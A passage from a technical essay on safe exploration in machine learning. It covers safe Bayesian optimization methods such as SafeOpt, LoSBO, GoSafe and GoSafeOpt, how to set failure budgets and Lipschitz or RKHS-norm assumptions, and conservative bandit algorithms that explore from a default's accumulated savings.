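If L is set ten times too high, the search takes 29 trials instead of one, but if L is only 20 per cent too low, the first trial goes over the edge. A designer with only one drone should therefore err on the high side.

The learner cannot determine L by measuring slopes as it goes. After one step with L = 2 it would observe a slope of 1, but halving L to take larger steps would be safe only if the slope were no steeper than 1 anywhere ahead. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that methods for estimating L from data don't suit such problems, because every query used for the estimate must already be safe.

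The formula gives the distance from a certified setting, which need not have been tested. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019), in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, use this in an algorithm called GoOSE. It applies the test repeatedly to the same data, so that newly certified settings can certify others before the next query. In a chain of m settings where each setting's lower bound certifies the next, GoOSE certifies them all in one iteration, while an older method needs m − 1.

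This extra reach comes from the Gaussian process, which may give an untested setting a higher lower bound than the Lipschitz constant L alone would justify. L cannot provide it, because two Lipschitz steps in a row never extend beyond a single full one. The safety of such a long jump therefore depends on how accurate the kernel is.

### What noise adds

Scores from real flights are noisy. The learner can repeat a flight and average the scores, which shrinks the error bar in proportion to one over the square root of the number of flights. The learner cannot certify any step until the error bar is smaller than the margin, so if the margin is half as large, it needs about four times as many flights.

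Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the learner uses error bars of two standard deviations, and it moves on once the error bar is half the margin. It then needs 4/m² flights at a stop with margin m, which is 4 flights when the margin is 1, 16 when it is 0.5 and 64 when it is 0.25. The steps are also half as long, because the error bar takes up half the margin. With L = 2 and s = 1, getting the margin below 0.05 now takes 11 steps and about 2,900 flights, roughly 1,260 of them at the last stop. Without noise it took five flights. A Gaussian process would reduce the total, because flights with neighbouring gains also provide evidence, but most of the flights would still be in the last stretch before the edge.

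The region near the safety threshold may not be worth exploring. GoOSE starts with a suggestion from an ordinary optimizer that does not account for safety. If the suggested setting is already certified as safe, the learner tests it. Otherwise, the learner tests only certified settings that could help determine whether the suggestion is safe. It drops the suggestion if even the most favourable reading of the data could not lead to a certificate. GoOSE therefore explores near the threshold only when the optimizer's suggestions call for it. Turchetta and colleagues give an example in which StageOpt spends many queries there although the best setting is already known to be safe.

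If the noise has a firm limit, the learner can do without probabilities. Fiedler and his co-authors propose an algorithm called LoSBO, which certifies x′ after a reading y at x if

y − E − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h,

where E is the largest error a reading can have. The step is (y − E − h)/L. For a drone with a true margin of 6 points, L = 100 points per unit of gain and E = 1, the reading is between 5 and 7 points above h, so the certified step is between 0.04 and 0.06. Once the true margin is below 2E, an unlucky reading may certify nothing new. Repeating the flight can still help, because LoSBO keeps every setting that any single reading has certified. Its safety guarantee holds with certainty if L and E are right, but one reading with an error larger than E can be enough to break it.

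### One budget for the whole run

If each query has an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the learner survives 100 queries with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Its chance of surviving 1,000 queries is about 1 in 23,000. The failure probability δ therefore has to cover the whole run. A designer who knows how many queries there will be can divide δ equally among them, as with the thirty drone flights. If nobody knows how long the run will last, the allowance for each query has to shrink over time. Giving query t an allowance of 6δ/(π²t²) keeps the total at or below δ however long the learner continues. With δ at 1 per cent, the first query gets 0.61 per cent and the tenth gets 0.0061 per cent.

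SafeOpt's theorem requires the confidence intervals to be correct for all settings and all queries at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. If they are, every query is safe, however many there are. If they aren't, several queries in a row may be unsafe, so δ is not the share of queries that go wrong. Fiedler and colleagues stress that this probability covers only randomness in the data, such as measurement noise. The safety function is fixed, so δ does not include the risk that an assumption about it is wrong.

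The budget should also cover every run that could cause the same loss. If 1,000 hospitals each tune a device with δ at 1 per cent, the guarantee allows ten of them, on average, to have an unsafe trial. That may be tolerable if each failure harms one patient slightly. If a single failure anywhere would be catastrophic for everyone, the hospitals have to divide one δ among them.

A small δ is surprisingly cheap. The sharper bound by Chowdhury and Gopalan, in the form that Fiedler and his co-authors give, sets the half-width of each interval, in standard deviations, at

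β = B + R · √(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))),

where B now bounds the RKHS norm itself, R measures the size of the noise and γ is the information term from SafeOpt's theorem. With B = 1, R = 0.4 and γ = 5, as before, lowering δ from 5 per cent to one in a thousand raises β from 2.7 to 3.0, and lowering it to one in a million raises it to 3.5. Since the number of measurements grows with the square of β, going from one in twenty to one in a million requires only about 70 per cent more of them.

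### When the loss has no upper limit

How small δ should be depends on what the learner could lose. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2022), a paper on tuning robot arms, describes δ as a way to set the designer's tolerance for unsafe evaluations. A larger δ makes more settings available and speeds up the search. This trade is sensible when an engineer can repair the damage, but it makes little sense for a catastrophe, because the learner would not survive to benefit from the faster search.

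The guarantee limits the probability of an unsafe query to δ, but not the damage it could cause. If a crash costs at most C, the designer can choose δ so that δ · C is less than the experiment is worth. At δ = 1 per cent, the possible loss of a 300-euro drone adds at most 3 euros to the expected cost. But if C has no upper limit, no δ above zero passes this check.

If the designer treats the loss from a crash as infinite, expected loss cannot rank the options. Even flying the starting controller again has a tiny chance of ending in a crash, so every option has the same infinite expected loss. The designer can still ask how much the experiment raises the probability of a crash compared with keeping the starting controller.

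This comparison has to include the chance that the assumptions are false. If that chance is q, the probability of an unsafe query is at most δ + q. An engineer who thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that L is too low gains almost nothing by lowering δ from one in a thousand to one in a million. LoSBO reduces δ to zero, but q remains. Limiting the loss from an unsafe query may be more effective. The novice helicopter pilot does this by staying low.

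### When disaster is the only signal

All of these steps depend on a margin that the learner can measure, but some trials show only whether disaster struck. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. After n trials without a failure, the failure rate is therefore below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. The figure of one in 190 for StageOpt's 564 clean trials comes from this rule.

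Under this rule, 300 flights without a crash support only a claim of less than one crash in 100 flights. A claim of less than one in 10,000 requires 30,000 flights without a crash. Collecting the evidence is also dangerous, because a drone that crashes on average once in 100 flights has only a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 without a crash. The result applies only to the pair of gains used in those flights, and provides no evidence about neighbouring pairs without a smoothness assumption.

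Clean records can also mislead through selection. If 1,000 operators each have one drone that crashes on one flight in five, about 12 of the drones will survive 20 flights. Each of those has a perfect record, from which its owner would calculate a crash rate below 15 per cent. Anyone who hears only from these owners will think the drones much safer than they are.

At a cliff, the safety value falls so suddenly that a learner cannot predict the drop from nearby trials. A success-or-failure signal is an extreme case. More generally, Turchetta and colleagues state that if the constraint has no regularity, a learner cannot infer whether a decision is safe without first trying it.

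A steep but continuous drop has a valid L, but exploring with it is very slow. Suppose the margin is 1 along a flat stretch one unit long, then falls to −1 within a distance of 0.001. L must be at least 2,000, so the certified step is 0.0005, even on the flat stretch. Crossing that stretch takes 2,000 trials, none of which reveals the coming drop. If the drop is a true jump, no finite L is valid, and the formula cannot certify any setting beyond those already known to be safe.

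Sukhija and colleagues agree that nobody can infer safety in advance across a discontinuity, but they argue that discontinuities are undesirable in practice and therefore rare. This is plausible for machines, because engineers try to design them without discontinuities, but less convincing for systems nobody designed, such as a patient's body.

When harm comes suddenly, the designer can often measure something that changes gradually beforehand. A robot arm takes no damage until it hits a wall, but its distance from the wall shrinks steadily as it approaches. A suitable safety value starts to fall well before the harm, at a rate the designer can bound, and the threshold h must be set high enough to leave room to stop. In the drone experiment that ended in a serious crash, the tracking score was not a suitable safety value because it kept improving as the controller became more dangerous.

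### Crossing a gap between safe regions

SafeOpt can fail to reach good settings even when the safety value is smooth. When the Lipschitz test certifies a setting, it also certifies every setting closer to the one already tried, so no step can jump over an unsafe setting. If unsafe settings separate two safe regions, SafeOpt stays in the region where it started, however many trials it makes.

*GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) can move between separate safe regions of gains if the learner can monitor the system during a trial. In SafeOpt, the learner picks the gains and finds out what happened only after the trial. But a robot with bad gains usually takes some time to reach an unsafe state, so GoSafe monitors the robot's state and, if necessary, switches to a backup controller, a set of gains already known to be safe from that state.

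GoSafe has to certify combinations of gains and starting states. It first runs SafeOpt from the normal starting state. It then starts trials from other states to find out where each known controller can take over safely. It tries gains outside the safe set only after these two steps. If the robot reaches the border of the states from which a backup is known to work, the backup takes over and the learner marks the trial as stopped. If the trial finishes without an intervention, its gains join the safe set, and SafeOpt can explore the new region around them.

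The safety theorem also covers these risky trials, and its guarantee holds for the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ. It assumes a safe seed set, known Lipschitz constants, a known bound on the RKHS norm and continuous monitoring. It also assumes that the gains and the starting state fully determine the robot's path, which rules out gusts of wind. GoSafe is guaranteed to find the global optimum, to within the chosen accuracy and with the same probability, only if the best controller keeps the robot away from the border of the states the learner can safely explore. Otherwise the backup interrupts that controller every time.

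Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a Furuta pendulum, a pole hinged to the end of a rotating arm, which falls over unless a controller balances it. The learner, which tuned two gains, spent 20 trials on ordinary SafeOpt and 100 on finding states for the backup, and then searched globally. The backup stopped most of the global trials early, but the search eventually found a second safe region with a slightly better controller. The pole did not fall in any of several complete runs. A method that only discourages unsafe trials needed over 100 fewer trials to find a similar controller, but it had 10 failures in one run, where it took 28 trials, and 7 in another, where it took 18.

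Exploring many starting states becomes impractical when the state has more than about three dimensions. GoSafeOpt avoids this by collecting backups during its safe trials. A controller that completes a safe trial must also be safe from every state it passed through, because what happens next depends only on the current state. According to *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), safe Bayesian optimization typically ignores this structure. GoSafeOpt stores each state on the controller's path with the controller's certified margin ℓ.

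During a risky trial, the robot may continue as long as some stored state lies within a distance of

ℓ / Lₓ − Ξ.

Here Lₓ bounds how fast the safety value can change with the state, and Ξ is the farthest the robot can move between two measurements. This is the step formula applied to the robot's position instead of its gains, with Ξ subtracted. If Lₓ is 2, Ξ is 1 centimetre, and a stored controller kept the arm at least 10 centimetres from a wall, the arm may stray up to 4 centimetres from the stored path before the backup takes over.

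Safety must also depend on the worst moment of the trial, such as the smallest distance from an obstacle. Sukhija and his co-authors exclude harm that builds up, because two controllers that are each safe alone could together exceed a limit on total harm. The method also needs enough time to intervene, so it would not help the learner facing two doors with no way back, or a doctor who has already injected a drug.

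In simulation, GoSafeOpt tuned two parameters of a controller for a seven-jointed robot arm, over 20 runs of 200 trials each. SafeOpt hardly improved on its starting controller. GoSafeOpt reached the separate safe region and came within 0.007 of the best score found by exhaustive search. On average, 99.9 per cent of its trials were safe, compared with 100 per cent for SafeOpt. The unsafe trials happened during ordinary local exploration, when no backup was ready. If each trial independently had a 0.1 per cent chance of being unsafe, about 18 per cent of 200-trial runs would include at least one unsafe trial.

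On the real arm, which had to follow a path near a wall, GoSafeOpt tuned three parameters in three runs of 50 trials without an unsafe trial. The controller it found was more aggressive than the manufacturer's and followed the path better. By the 3/n rule, 150 trials without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 2 per cent. The theorem does not rule out such a rate, because the experiments used fixed error bars. Fiedler and colleagues report a β of 3 for GoSafe and 4 for GoSafeOpt, and warn that such choices invalidate the theoretical safety guarantees.

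## What must be known about the unknown function

Most of the experiments so far used error bars of two to four standard deviations, which were picked by hand rather than derived from SafeOpt's theorem. For 100 queries, a failure probability δ of 1 per cent and an information term γ of 10, the 2015 formula gives about 1,500 standard deviations on either side of the mean. To get a guarantee, the designer must supply five things before the first query: a seed set, a bound on the noise, a Lipschitz constant L, a kernel and a bound B on the RKHS norm. Some of these are much easier to know than others.

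### Seed, noise and slope

The algorithm assumes that the settings in the seed set are safe on this machine today. An engineer can often vouch for them, because the seed is usually a controller that is already running. If the assumption is false, the first query may cause a catastrophe, and the algorithm cannot prevent it because it does not check the seed. If the seed is only barely safe, the learner may never be able to certify any other settings as safe.

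Later versions of the theorem replace the fixed limit on the noise with a weaker requirement that the noise be sub-Gaussian, meaning that large errors are at least as rare as under a normal distribution with a known standard deviation R. This is probably the easiest assumption to check, because the designer can repeat the seed setting fifty times and look at the spread without trying anything new. But the noise may be larger at other settings, since an aggressive controller can shake a drone more than a gentle one. If R is too low, the learner may treat a lucky reading as evidence of a safety margin.

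Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, note that network delays and readings from radar or lidar produce large errors more often than the usual assumption about noise allows. Their method draws samples from the noise distribution before each query and uses the largest sampled error as the bound. For a single function, suppose the designer accepts a 1 per cent chance that a new error exceeds the bound, and wants 99 per cent confidence that every bound in the run meets that limit. The method then needs 508 samples for the first query and 966 for the tenth. The 1 per cent applies to each query separately, so unlike δ, it does not limit the risk of a long run. The designer must also be able to sample the noise and must still know the RKHS norm.

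The Lipschitz constant L is harder to determine. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, say that an engineer can derive it from physical knowledge or a high-fidelity simulation.

A finite number of readings can show that L, the assumed limit on the function's steepness, is too low, but not that it is high enough. L must be at least as large as the steepness between any two exact readings, but the function could still dip steeply between two tested settings or drop sharply just beyond the last one.

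Once numbers are added, an example from *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) shows how much steeper an unknown function can be just beyond the values a learner has tried. At every step, a system's distance from its target is multiplied by a. If a is 0.9999 the distance shrinks, and if a is 1.0001 it grows without limit. Suppose the distance starts at 1 and the trial lasts 100,000 steps. The first system ends within 0.00005 of its target and the second about 22,000 away. A learner that kept a at or below 0.9999 would never measure a slope above 5 in the final distance as a function of a, but between 0.9999 and 1.0001 the average slope is about 110 million. Shorter trials would make the change in slope smaller, because the unstable system's distance would have less time to grow.

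### The kernel and the norm

A reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) is the set of all functions that have a finite norm under a given kernel. Choosing a kernel and a bound B together therefore means assuming that f belongs to this space and has a norm of at most B.

A value of B can be interpreted only after the designer has fixed the kernel. In the earlier example, a function that equals 1 at one setting and −1 at another had a squared norm of at least 20 because the kernel gave the two values a correlation of 0.9. If that kernel is a squared exponential, a common choice that produces very smooth functions, halving its length-scale lowers the correlation to 0.66 and the minimum squared norm to 5.8, although the function is the same.

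On a continuous range of settings, a function with a finite norm under a short length-scale may have no finite norm under a longer one. Many kernels can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, so Tokmak, Krishnan and their co-authors consider the assumption of a finite norm generally harmless. But the norm of the approximation may grow as the approximation gets closer, and the safety theorem requires a numerical bound on the norm.

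Fiedler et al. (2024) generated functions with a Matérn kernel and ran SafeOpt with a length-scale four times too long. They report safety violations in 12.57 per cent of all runs, and in 943 of 10,000 runs for the worst function. These figures cannot both be right, since the worst function's violation rate cannot be lower than the average, but either is roughly ten times the 1 per cent that δ allowed. Using a squared exponential kernel with the correct length-scale on Matérn functions made almost no difference to performance.

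Ordinary Bayesian optimization often fits the length-scale during the run, which is dangerous when every query has to be safe. If the first few flights happen to score about the same, a long length-scale fits them well, and the error bars shrink even at gains far from any the drone has flown with.

B, the upper bound on the function's norm, is the hardest of the five to determine. Fiedler and his co-authors go through the known ways of writing the norm and find none that an engineer could use. For a kernel that depends only on the difference between two settings, the norm is a kind of energy that gives heavy weight to rapid oscillations. This helps intuition, but an engineer who knows that a drone starts to wobble at high gains cannot turn that into "B = 10". Other formulas calculate the norm from the function's exact values, but finitely many values give only a lower bound. Data can therefore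 show that B is too small but never that it is large enough, as with L.

The paper concludes that, as far as its authors know, nobody can currently derive a numerical bound on the norm from realistic knowledge except in trivial cases. It suggests that this problem has received so little attention because many other kernel methods only need the norm to be finite and never use its value.

### Two standard deviations in practice

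For their own tests, Fiedler and colleagues replaced the 2015 formula with a bound that follows from a thesis by Abbasi-Yadkori. It sets the half-width of each interval, in standard deviations, at

β = B + (R/√λ) · √(ln det(I + K/λ) − 2 ln δ).

K is again the matrix of kernel values between the settings already tested, and λ is the noise variance the designer enters in the Gaussian process. The learner can calculate the determinant from its own queries, so nobody has to work out γ in advance. If λ equals R² and the queries carry the same information as in the example with 1,500 standard deviations, β is B + 5.4. With B = 10, β is 15.4, and most of it comes from B. Fiedler and his co-authors call SafeOpt with this formula Real-β-SafeOpt.

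The first test checked the common choice of β = 2 without running an optimizer. It used 100 random functions with norm 10 and, for each one, 10,000 sets of 100 noisy measurements. On average, a function left the two-standard-deviation band somewhere in 2,727 of its 10,000 sets. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, so the failures must have been concentrated in some functions. The test was hard because the measurements came from the interval between 0 and 1, while the check covered everything from −2 to 2.

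They then ran the algorithms on 100 functions, 10,000 times each, with 20 queries per run. The true norm was 10 and δ was 1 per cent. Final performance in the table is how far the recommended setting lies above h, as a share of what the best setting would achieve.

| | β fixed at 2 | B = 2.5 | B = 10 (true norm) | B = 20 | LoSBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with an unsafe query, average | 3.95% | 0.859% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
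| Runs with an unsafe query, worst function | 28.62% | 13.38% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Runs that never started exploring | 1.93% | 3.16% | 30.40% | 68.34% | 0.018% |
| Final performance | 88.75% | 88.76% | 82.45% | 76.69% | 90.90% |

For the worst function, 2,862 of the 10,000 runs with β = 2 broke the safety limit. With the modern bound, no runs broke it when the norm was set to its true value, but 1,338 did when the norm was set to 2.5, a quarter of the true value.

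The average failure rate for B = 2.5 is below 1 per cent, which a company that tunes thousands of different machines might accept. But the theorem's δ is supposed to limit the failure rate for every function that meets the assumptions, not just the average. Someone who owns one drone cannot tell whether its function is one of those on which 13 per cent of runs fail.

Setting B too high on purpose doesn't solve the problem. Almost a third of the runs never got started with the correct value, and more than two thirds never did when it was doubled. An engineer also wouldn't know how high to set B, because nobody knows what counts as a large norm for a drone.

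Fiedler and colleagues accept that SafeOpt has a good record on real machines, but conclude that the algorithms, as used in practice, behave cautiously without enforcing a hard safety limit. That seems right. A β of 2 may well suit a particular robot, and an engineer who can tolerate a few crashes can find out by trying it. If a crash would be catastrophic, the engineer cannot tune β this way.

### Certifying with the slope alone

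LoSBO (Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization) drops both the kernel and B from the safety test. It certifies x′ as safe after a reading y at x if y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h, where E is the largest possible measurement error.

The proof of safety is by induction and uses no probability. All settings in the seed set are safe by assumption. Suppose everything certified so far is safe, and the learner tests one of those settings, x. The reading is y = f(x) + ε, where |ε| ≤ E, so f(x) is at least y − E. For any newly certified x′, f(x′) ≥ f(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h, so the enlarged set is also safe.

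LoSBO still uses a Gaussian process to choose which certified setting to test next. A bad kernel can slow the search but cannot make it unsafe, so the designer can adjust β even during a run. In the experiments, LoSBO used β = 2 on functions with norm 10. This is overconfident, and Fiedler and his co-authors think it helped LoSBO find better settings.

LoSBO also assumes less about f than SafeOpt does. For a squared exponential kernel with a standard deviation of 1 and length-scale l, a norm of at most B implies that B/l is a valid Lipschitz constant. The reverse does not hold, because a function with a kink can have a modest Lipschitz constant but no finite norm under that kernel. LoSBO's assumption about noise is stricter, though, because it excludes normally distributed noise, which is sub-Gaussian but unbounded.

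In exchange, LoSBO loses SafeOpt's guarantee that the learner will eventually explore everything it can reach. The proof of that guarantee relies on the Gaussian process's intervals narrowing until they certify the next setting. LoSBO certifies settings only from a single reading with E subtracted, so narrower intervals don't help. Fiedler and his co-authors suspect that LoSBO gets stuck on some functions, though they found none in their experiments. This is a good trade when the risk is catastrophic, because a stalled search wastes time but doesn't destroy the drone.

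If f(x) is barely above h, at the edge of the safe set, a noisy reading can fall below h and look like a safety violation, which might trigger an expensive emergency stop. Doubling E avoids these false alarms but makes the steps smaller. The experiments used the doubled value.

The zeros in LoSBO's column are expected, because the theorem rules out unsafe queries when L and E are valid. The researchers had made up the functions themselves, so they could set L by calculating the steepest slope on a fine grid and adding 10 per cent. The experiments therefore show that LoSBO explores well when L is right, but they don't test how often an engineer would get L right. An engineer can at least debate a slope limit with colleagues. In a system like the one with a = 1.0001, though, a valid L might be so large that the learner would hardly explore.

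The paper also proposes LoS-GP-UCB, a version for problems with more parameters. Each reading certifies a ball around the tested setting as safe, and the algorithm searches each ball separately, so it needs no grid. In one dimension it did slightly worse than LoSBO but better than Real-β-SafeOpt.

### Estimating the norm from data

Tokmak, Krishnan and their co-authors accept the criticism of B but reject the remedy because, they argue, L and E are also unknown, and estimating L is about as hard as estimating the norm. Their algorithm keeps a SafeOpt-style safety test and recalculates B as data come in. It needs no separate L, because a bound on the norm also limits how fast the function can change.

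Before each query, the algorithm builds 1,000 random functions that all match the measurements so far, up to noise, and differ elsewhere. Each is a weighted sum of kernel functions, so its norm is easy to calculate. The algorithm discards a limited number of the largest norms as outliers and takes the largest remaining one as B. A neural network also estimates the unknown function's norm from the data. This second estimate can only make B more cautious, and the theorem does not depend on it.

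The first theorem guarantees, with confidence at least 1 − κ, that the estimate B is at least as large as the true norm with probability at least 1 − γ. This γ is a failure probability and is unrelated to SafeOpt's information term. The safety theorem then guarantees, with the same confidence, that all queries in the run are safe with probability at least (1 − γ)(1 − δ). The experiments used γ = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and κ = 0.01, so the guaranteed probability of a safe run was 89.1 per cent, which allows an unsafe query in about one run in nine. The designer can lower γ by generating more random functions, but γ = 0.001 requires at least 6,600 for each estimate.

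All of this depends on the paper's Assumption 2, that the norms of the random functions and the norm of the true function are independent draws from the same probability distribution. Under that assumption, with 1,000 random functions, the true function's norm has a 1 in 1,001 chance of being the largest. But the drone's score function is one fixed function that was not drawn from any distribution.

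Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that the random functions "impose a prior on f" and that their method is essentially Bayesian. In defence, they argue that SafeOpt's fixed B also restricts which functions are possible, and is chosen without using the data.

So the method still depends on a prior, but the designer now sets it by choosing a number of terms and a range of weights instead of choosing B. By default, each random function is a sum of 500 terms whose weights lie between −1 and 1. Tokmak and colleagues note that this allows a norm of up to 500. However, reaching that norm would require all the terms to line up. Before any data come in, the average squared norm is 500/3, so a typical norm is about 13 and a norm of 100 would practically never occur. Doubling the range of the weights would double all the norms.

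Data are of limited help because a fatal dip would be somewhere the learner has not tested. The random functions agree with the measurements where it has tested, but elsewhere they depend on the designer's choices. The new form still has the advantage that an engineer can plot a few of the random functions and judge whether they vary too little, which is impossible with a bare number like B = 10.

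The researchers tested the estimate on 200 functions with norms between 1 and 10, and it was too low for two of them. The test was favourable to the estimate because the test functions were random sums of kernel functions, much like those the algorithm generates, and because the measurements came from the whole range of settings, including settings a cautious learner could not have tried.

On a function with norm 5, SafeOpt with B = 1 made unsafe queries, and with B = 25 it stayed safe but did not find the optimum in the available trials. The full algorithm stayed safe and found the optimum. One reason is that it also estimates separate norms for small regions around the tested settings. Functions often vary most sharply where they are unsafe, so the norm of the whole function can be much larger than the norm near the seed.

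Six simulated control tasks were closer to real use. The researchers trained a policy in a simulator and then changed the simulated world, for example by adding wind to a spacecraft landing task. The old policy was still safe but no longer the best, and the algorithm had to learn a constant correction to the policy's actions, with one to eight parameters. The algorithm improved the reward in all six tasks without a safety violation. SafeOpt with a small norm often broke the safety limit, which in the landing task meant a crash. With a large norm, it mostly explored very little or stopped early.

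The last test used a real Furuta pendulum, the pole on a rotating arm on which Baumann and colleagues had tried GoSafe. The algorithm considerably improved two of the controller's gains over 30 trials. All 30 were safe, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10 per cent per trial. The researchers also set the kernel's length-scale to 0.2 for the pendulum instead of their standard 0.1, so some knowledge about the machine still came from a person.

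### Correcting the model along the way

Another approach starts with a rough model and corrects it during the run. Tokmak and colleagues mention a 2019 method by Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause that gradually shortens the length-scale and raises the norm bound, so that the model eventually contains the true function. The method gives no safety guarantee and no way to detect when the model has reached that point. In an ordinary search, it is enough for the model to become correct eventually, but here an early query can cause irreversible harm.

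*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) describes a different correction, called online conformal prediction, which Zhang and colleagues applied to safe Bayesian optimization in 2024. The designer chooses an acceptable share of unsafe queries. After each query, the algorithm compares the actual share with this target and widens the error bars if there have been too many violations. This can make up for a bad kernel without anyone knowing B. But the guarantee only limits the rate of violations, so a target of 5 per cent allows five unsafe queries in a hundred. The algorithm also narrows the error bars when violations are absent, so it takes more risk the longer nothing goes wrong. The method suits problems where a violation means a poor film recommendation or mild discomfort. It does not suit catastrophic failures, because the algorithm needs violations to learn that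 its error bars are too narrow, and the first one ends the run.

A designer can also build more prior knowledge into the model. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls safety without prior knowledge "generally ill-posed", because no policy can be certified safe without assumptions about the unknown system. It assumes a prior model of the system's dynamics and a known bound on the RKHS norm of that model's error, and requires this knowledge to be enough to certify at least one policy. A good simulator can make these conditions much easier to meet, since the learner only has to learn the difference between the simulator and the real drone, which may be small and smooth. But the engineer still has to bound the simulator's error in the RKHS norm before the first flight, and nobody knows how to do this.

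## Conservative bandits: exploring out of accumulated savings

SafeOpt needs a bound on how complex an unknown function is, and engineers have no good way to get one. But they often know from years of records how well their present system performs, and conservative bandit algorithms use this as a baseline. The learner has a default option with a known average reward, and it may try anything else as long as its total reward never falls too far below what the default would have earned. The method doesn't need neighbouring options to behave alike, so the options can be unrelated, such as two designs for a web page.

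### A budget for experiments

A multi-armed bandit is a repeated choice among a fixed set of options, called arms after the levers of slot machines. In each round the learner plays one arm and sees only that arm's reward. Arm i has an average reward μᵢ between 0 and 1, and playing it does not affect the rewards in later rounds.

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, add a default arm, numbered 0. Their example is Zonlex, a fictional company that earns money from clicks on its website. It wants to test new content but cannot afford to lose more than 10 per cent of its revenue at any point. The constraint is

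μ(I₁) + μ(I₂) + … + μ(Iₜ) ≥ (1 − α) · μ₀ · t for every round t,

where Iₛ is the arm played in round s and α is the share the company can afford to lose. The budget is the left side minus the right side. A default round adds αμ₀ to it, and a round with arm i adds μᵢ − (1 − α)μ₀, which is negative if the arm is bad enough.

Suppose α is 0.1 and the default gives a reward of 0.5. Each default round adds 0.05 to the budget. An untested arm might give no reward, in which case one trial reduces the budget by 0.45, so nine default rounds are needed to cover one trial. If α were 0.01, the same trial would take 99 default rounds.

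The algorithm, Conservative UCB, builds on the standard UCB (upper confidence bound) method. It computes an interval for the mean of every arm and picks the arm with the highest upper bound, as UCB would. It then sums the lower bounds of the arms played in all earlier rounds and the arm it has just picked, and subtracts (1 − α)μ₀t. The result is a lower bound on what the budget would be after playing that arm. If this bound is zero or more, the algorithm plays the arm; otherwise it plays the default. The constraint holds in every round as long as all the intervals are correct, which has probability at least 1 − δ.

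The sum uses the latest lower bounds for old trials too, so an arm that turns out well restores some of the savings its early trials used. Suppose one alternative has an average reward of 0.6, the rewards have a standard deviation of 1, and δ is 1 per cent. With the paper's simplest formula for the intervals, and if the observed averages match the true one, the lower bound stays at zero for about the first hundred trials, and each of them uses the savings from nine default rounds. Later trials use less. After some 680 trials and 1,600 default rounds, the learner can keep choosing the alternative without returning to the default. Each default round earned 0.1 less than the better arm would have, so caution lowers the total reward by about 160 units, however long the run continues.

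### What caution costs

The obvious way to meet the constraint is to save first and experiment later. BudgetFirst, the simple method that Wu and colleagues use for comparison, plays only the default until its savings cover the worst regret that UCB could have, then runs UCB without further checks. With K alternatives and n rounds, its regret is of the order of

√(Kn) / (αμ₀),

ignoring logarithms, so caution multiplies the regret by 1/(αμ₀). Conservative UCB has a regret of at most the order of

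√(Kn) + K/(αμ₀),

so the price of caution is a separate term that hardly grows with n. With four alternatives, a million rounds and αμ₀ = 0.05, the formulas give 40,000 for BudgetFirst and 2,080 for Conservative UCB, leaving out constants and logarithms.

The constants in the regret bound matter for short runs, though. In the example with one alternative, the full theorem gives a bound of about 7,700 over 10,000 rounds, whereas always playing the default would lose only 1,000.

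Wu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid the extra regret caused by the constraint. For any algorithm that meets the constraint, some set of arms makes its expected regret at least of the order of √(Kn) or K/(αμ₀), whichever is larger. The proof uses the constraint only in the last round, so requiring it in every round makes the problem no harder in the worst case, up to a logarithmic factor. The extra regret is small if the default is nearly the best arm and most alternatives are clearly worse, because the learner soon discards the bad arms and loses little by playing the default while it saves.

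In the paper's simulations, the default had a mean reward of 0.5, one alternative had 0.6 and three had 0.4. With α = 0.1, Conservative UCB eventually did almost as well as unconstrained UCB, and knowing μ₀ in advance made little difference. An earlier algorithm, Unbalanced MOSS, had clearly lower regret because it explored early, but it broke the constraint in the first part of the run.

If an adversary chooses the rewards, the extra term in the paper's bound grows with 1/(αμ₀)² instead of 1/(αμ₀). Wu and colleagues leave open whether this is a real difficulty or a weakness of their algorithm or proof.

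### Actions that share evidence

A company with thousands of possible advertisements cannot test each one separately. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) describes each action by a list of d features and assumes that its average reward is a weighted sum of them. The weights are unknown but the same for all actions, so testing one advertisement gives evidence about others. The features may depend on context, such as who is visiting the page.

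The CLUCB algorithm keeps a set of all the weights that are plausible given the data. It picks the action with the highest possible reward under any of these weights, but plays it only if the constraint would hold under the worst of them. Otherwise it plays the default action. The number of rounds in which it plays the default stays below a limit that does not depend on the length of the run, because the possible shortfall from m experiments grows roughly like √m, while the shortfall the constraint allows grows in proportion to m and eventually exceeds it.

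A fixed limit on default rounds can still be very large. With four features, a δ of 0.001, savings of 0.05 per default round and the other constants at simple values, the proof gives a limit of about 470 million. CLUCB did much better in simulations than this limit suggests. With 100 actions and the tenth best as the baseline, its average loss per round approached that of the unconstrained algorithm within 40,000 rounds. CLUCB never broke the constraint in the first 1,000 rounds, while the unconstrained algorithm did so in many of them.

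Both papers also cover a default whose reward the learner has to estimate. *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (Cheng, 2026) shows that the usual check counts the same uncertainty twice. Suppose α is 0.05, the candidate is an exact copy of the default, and the learner knows only that the default's reward is between 0.4 and 0.6. Comparing the worst case for the candidate with the best case for the default gives 0.4 − 0.95 × 0.6 = −0.17, so the copy looks risky. But the two rewards are equal, so the copy adds at least 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 to the budget.

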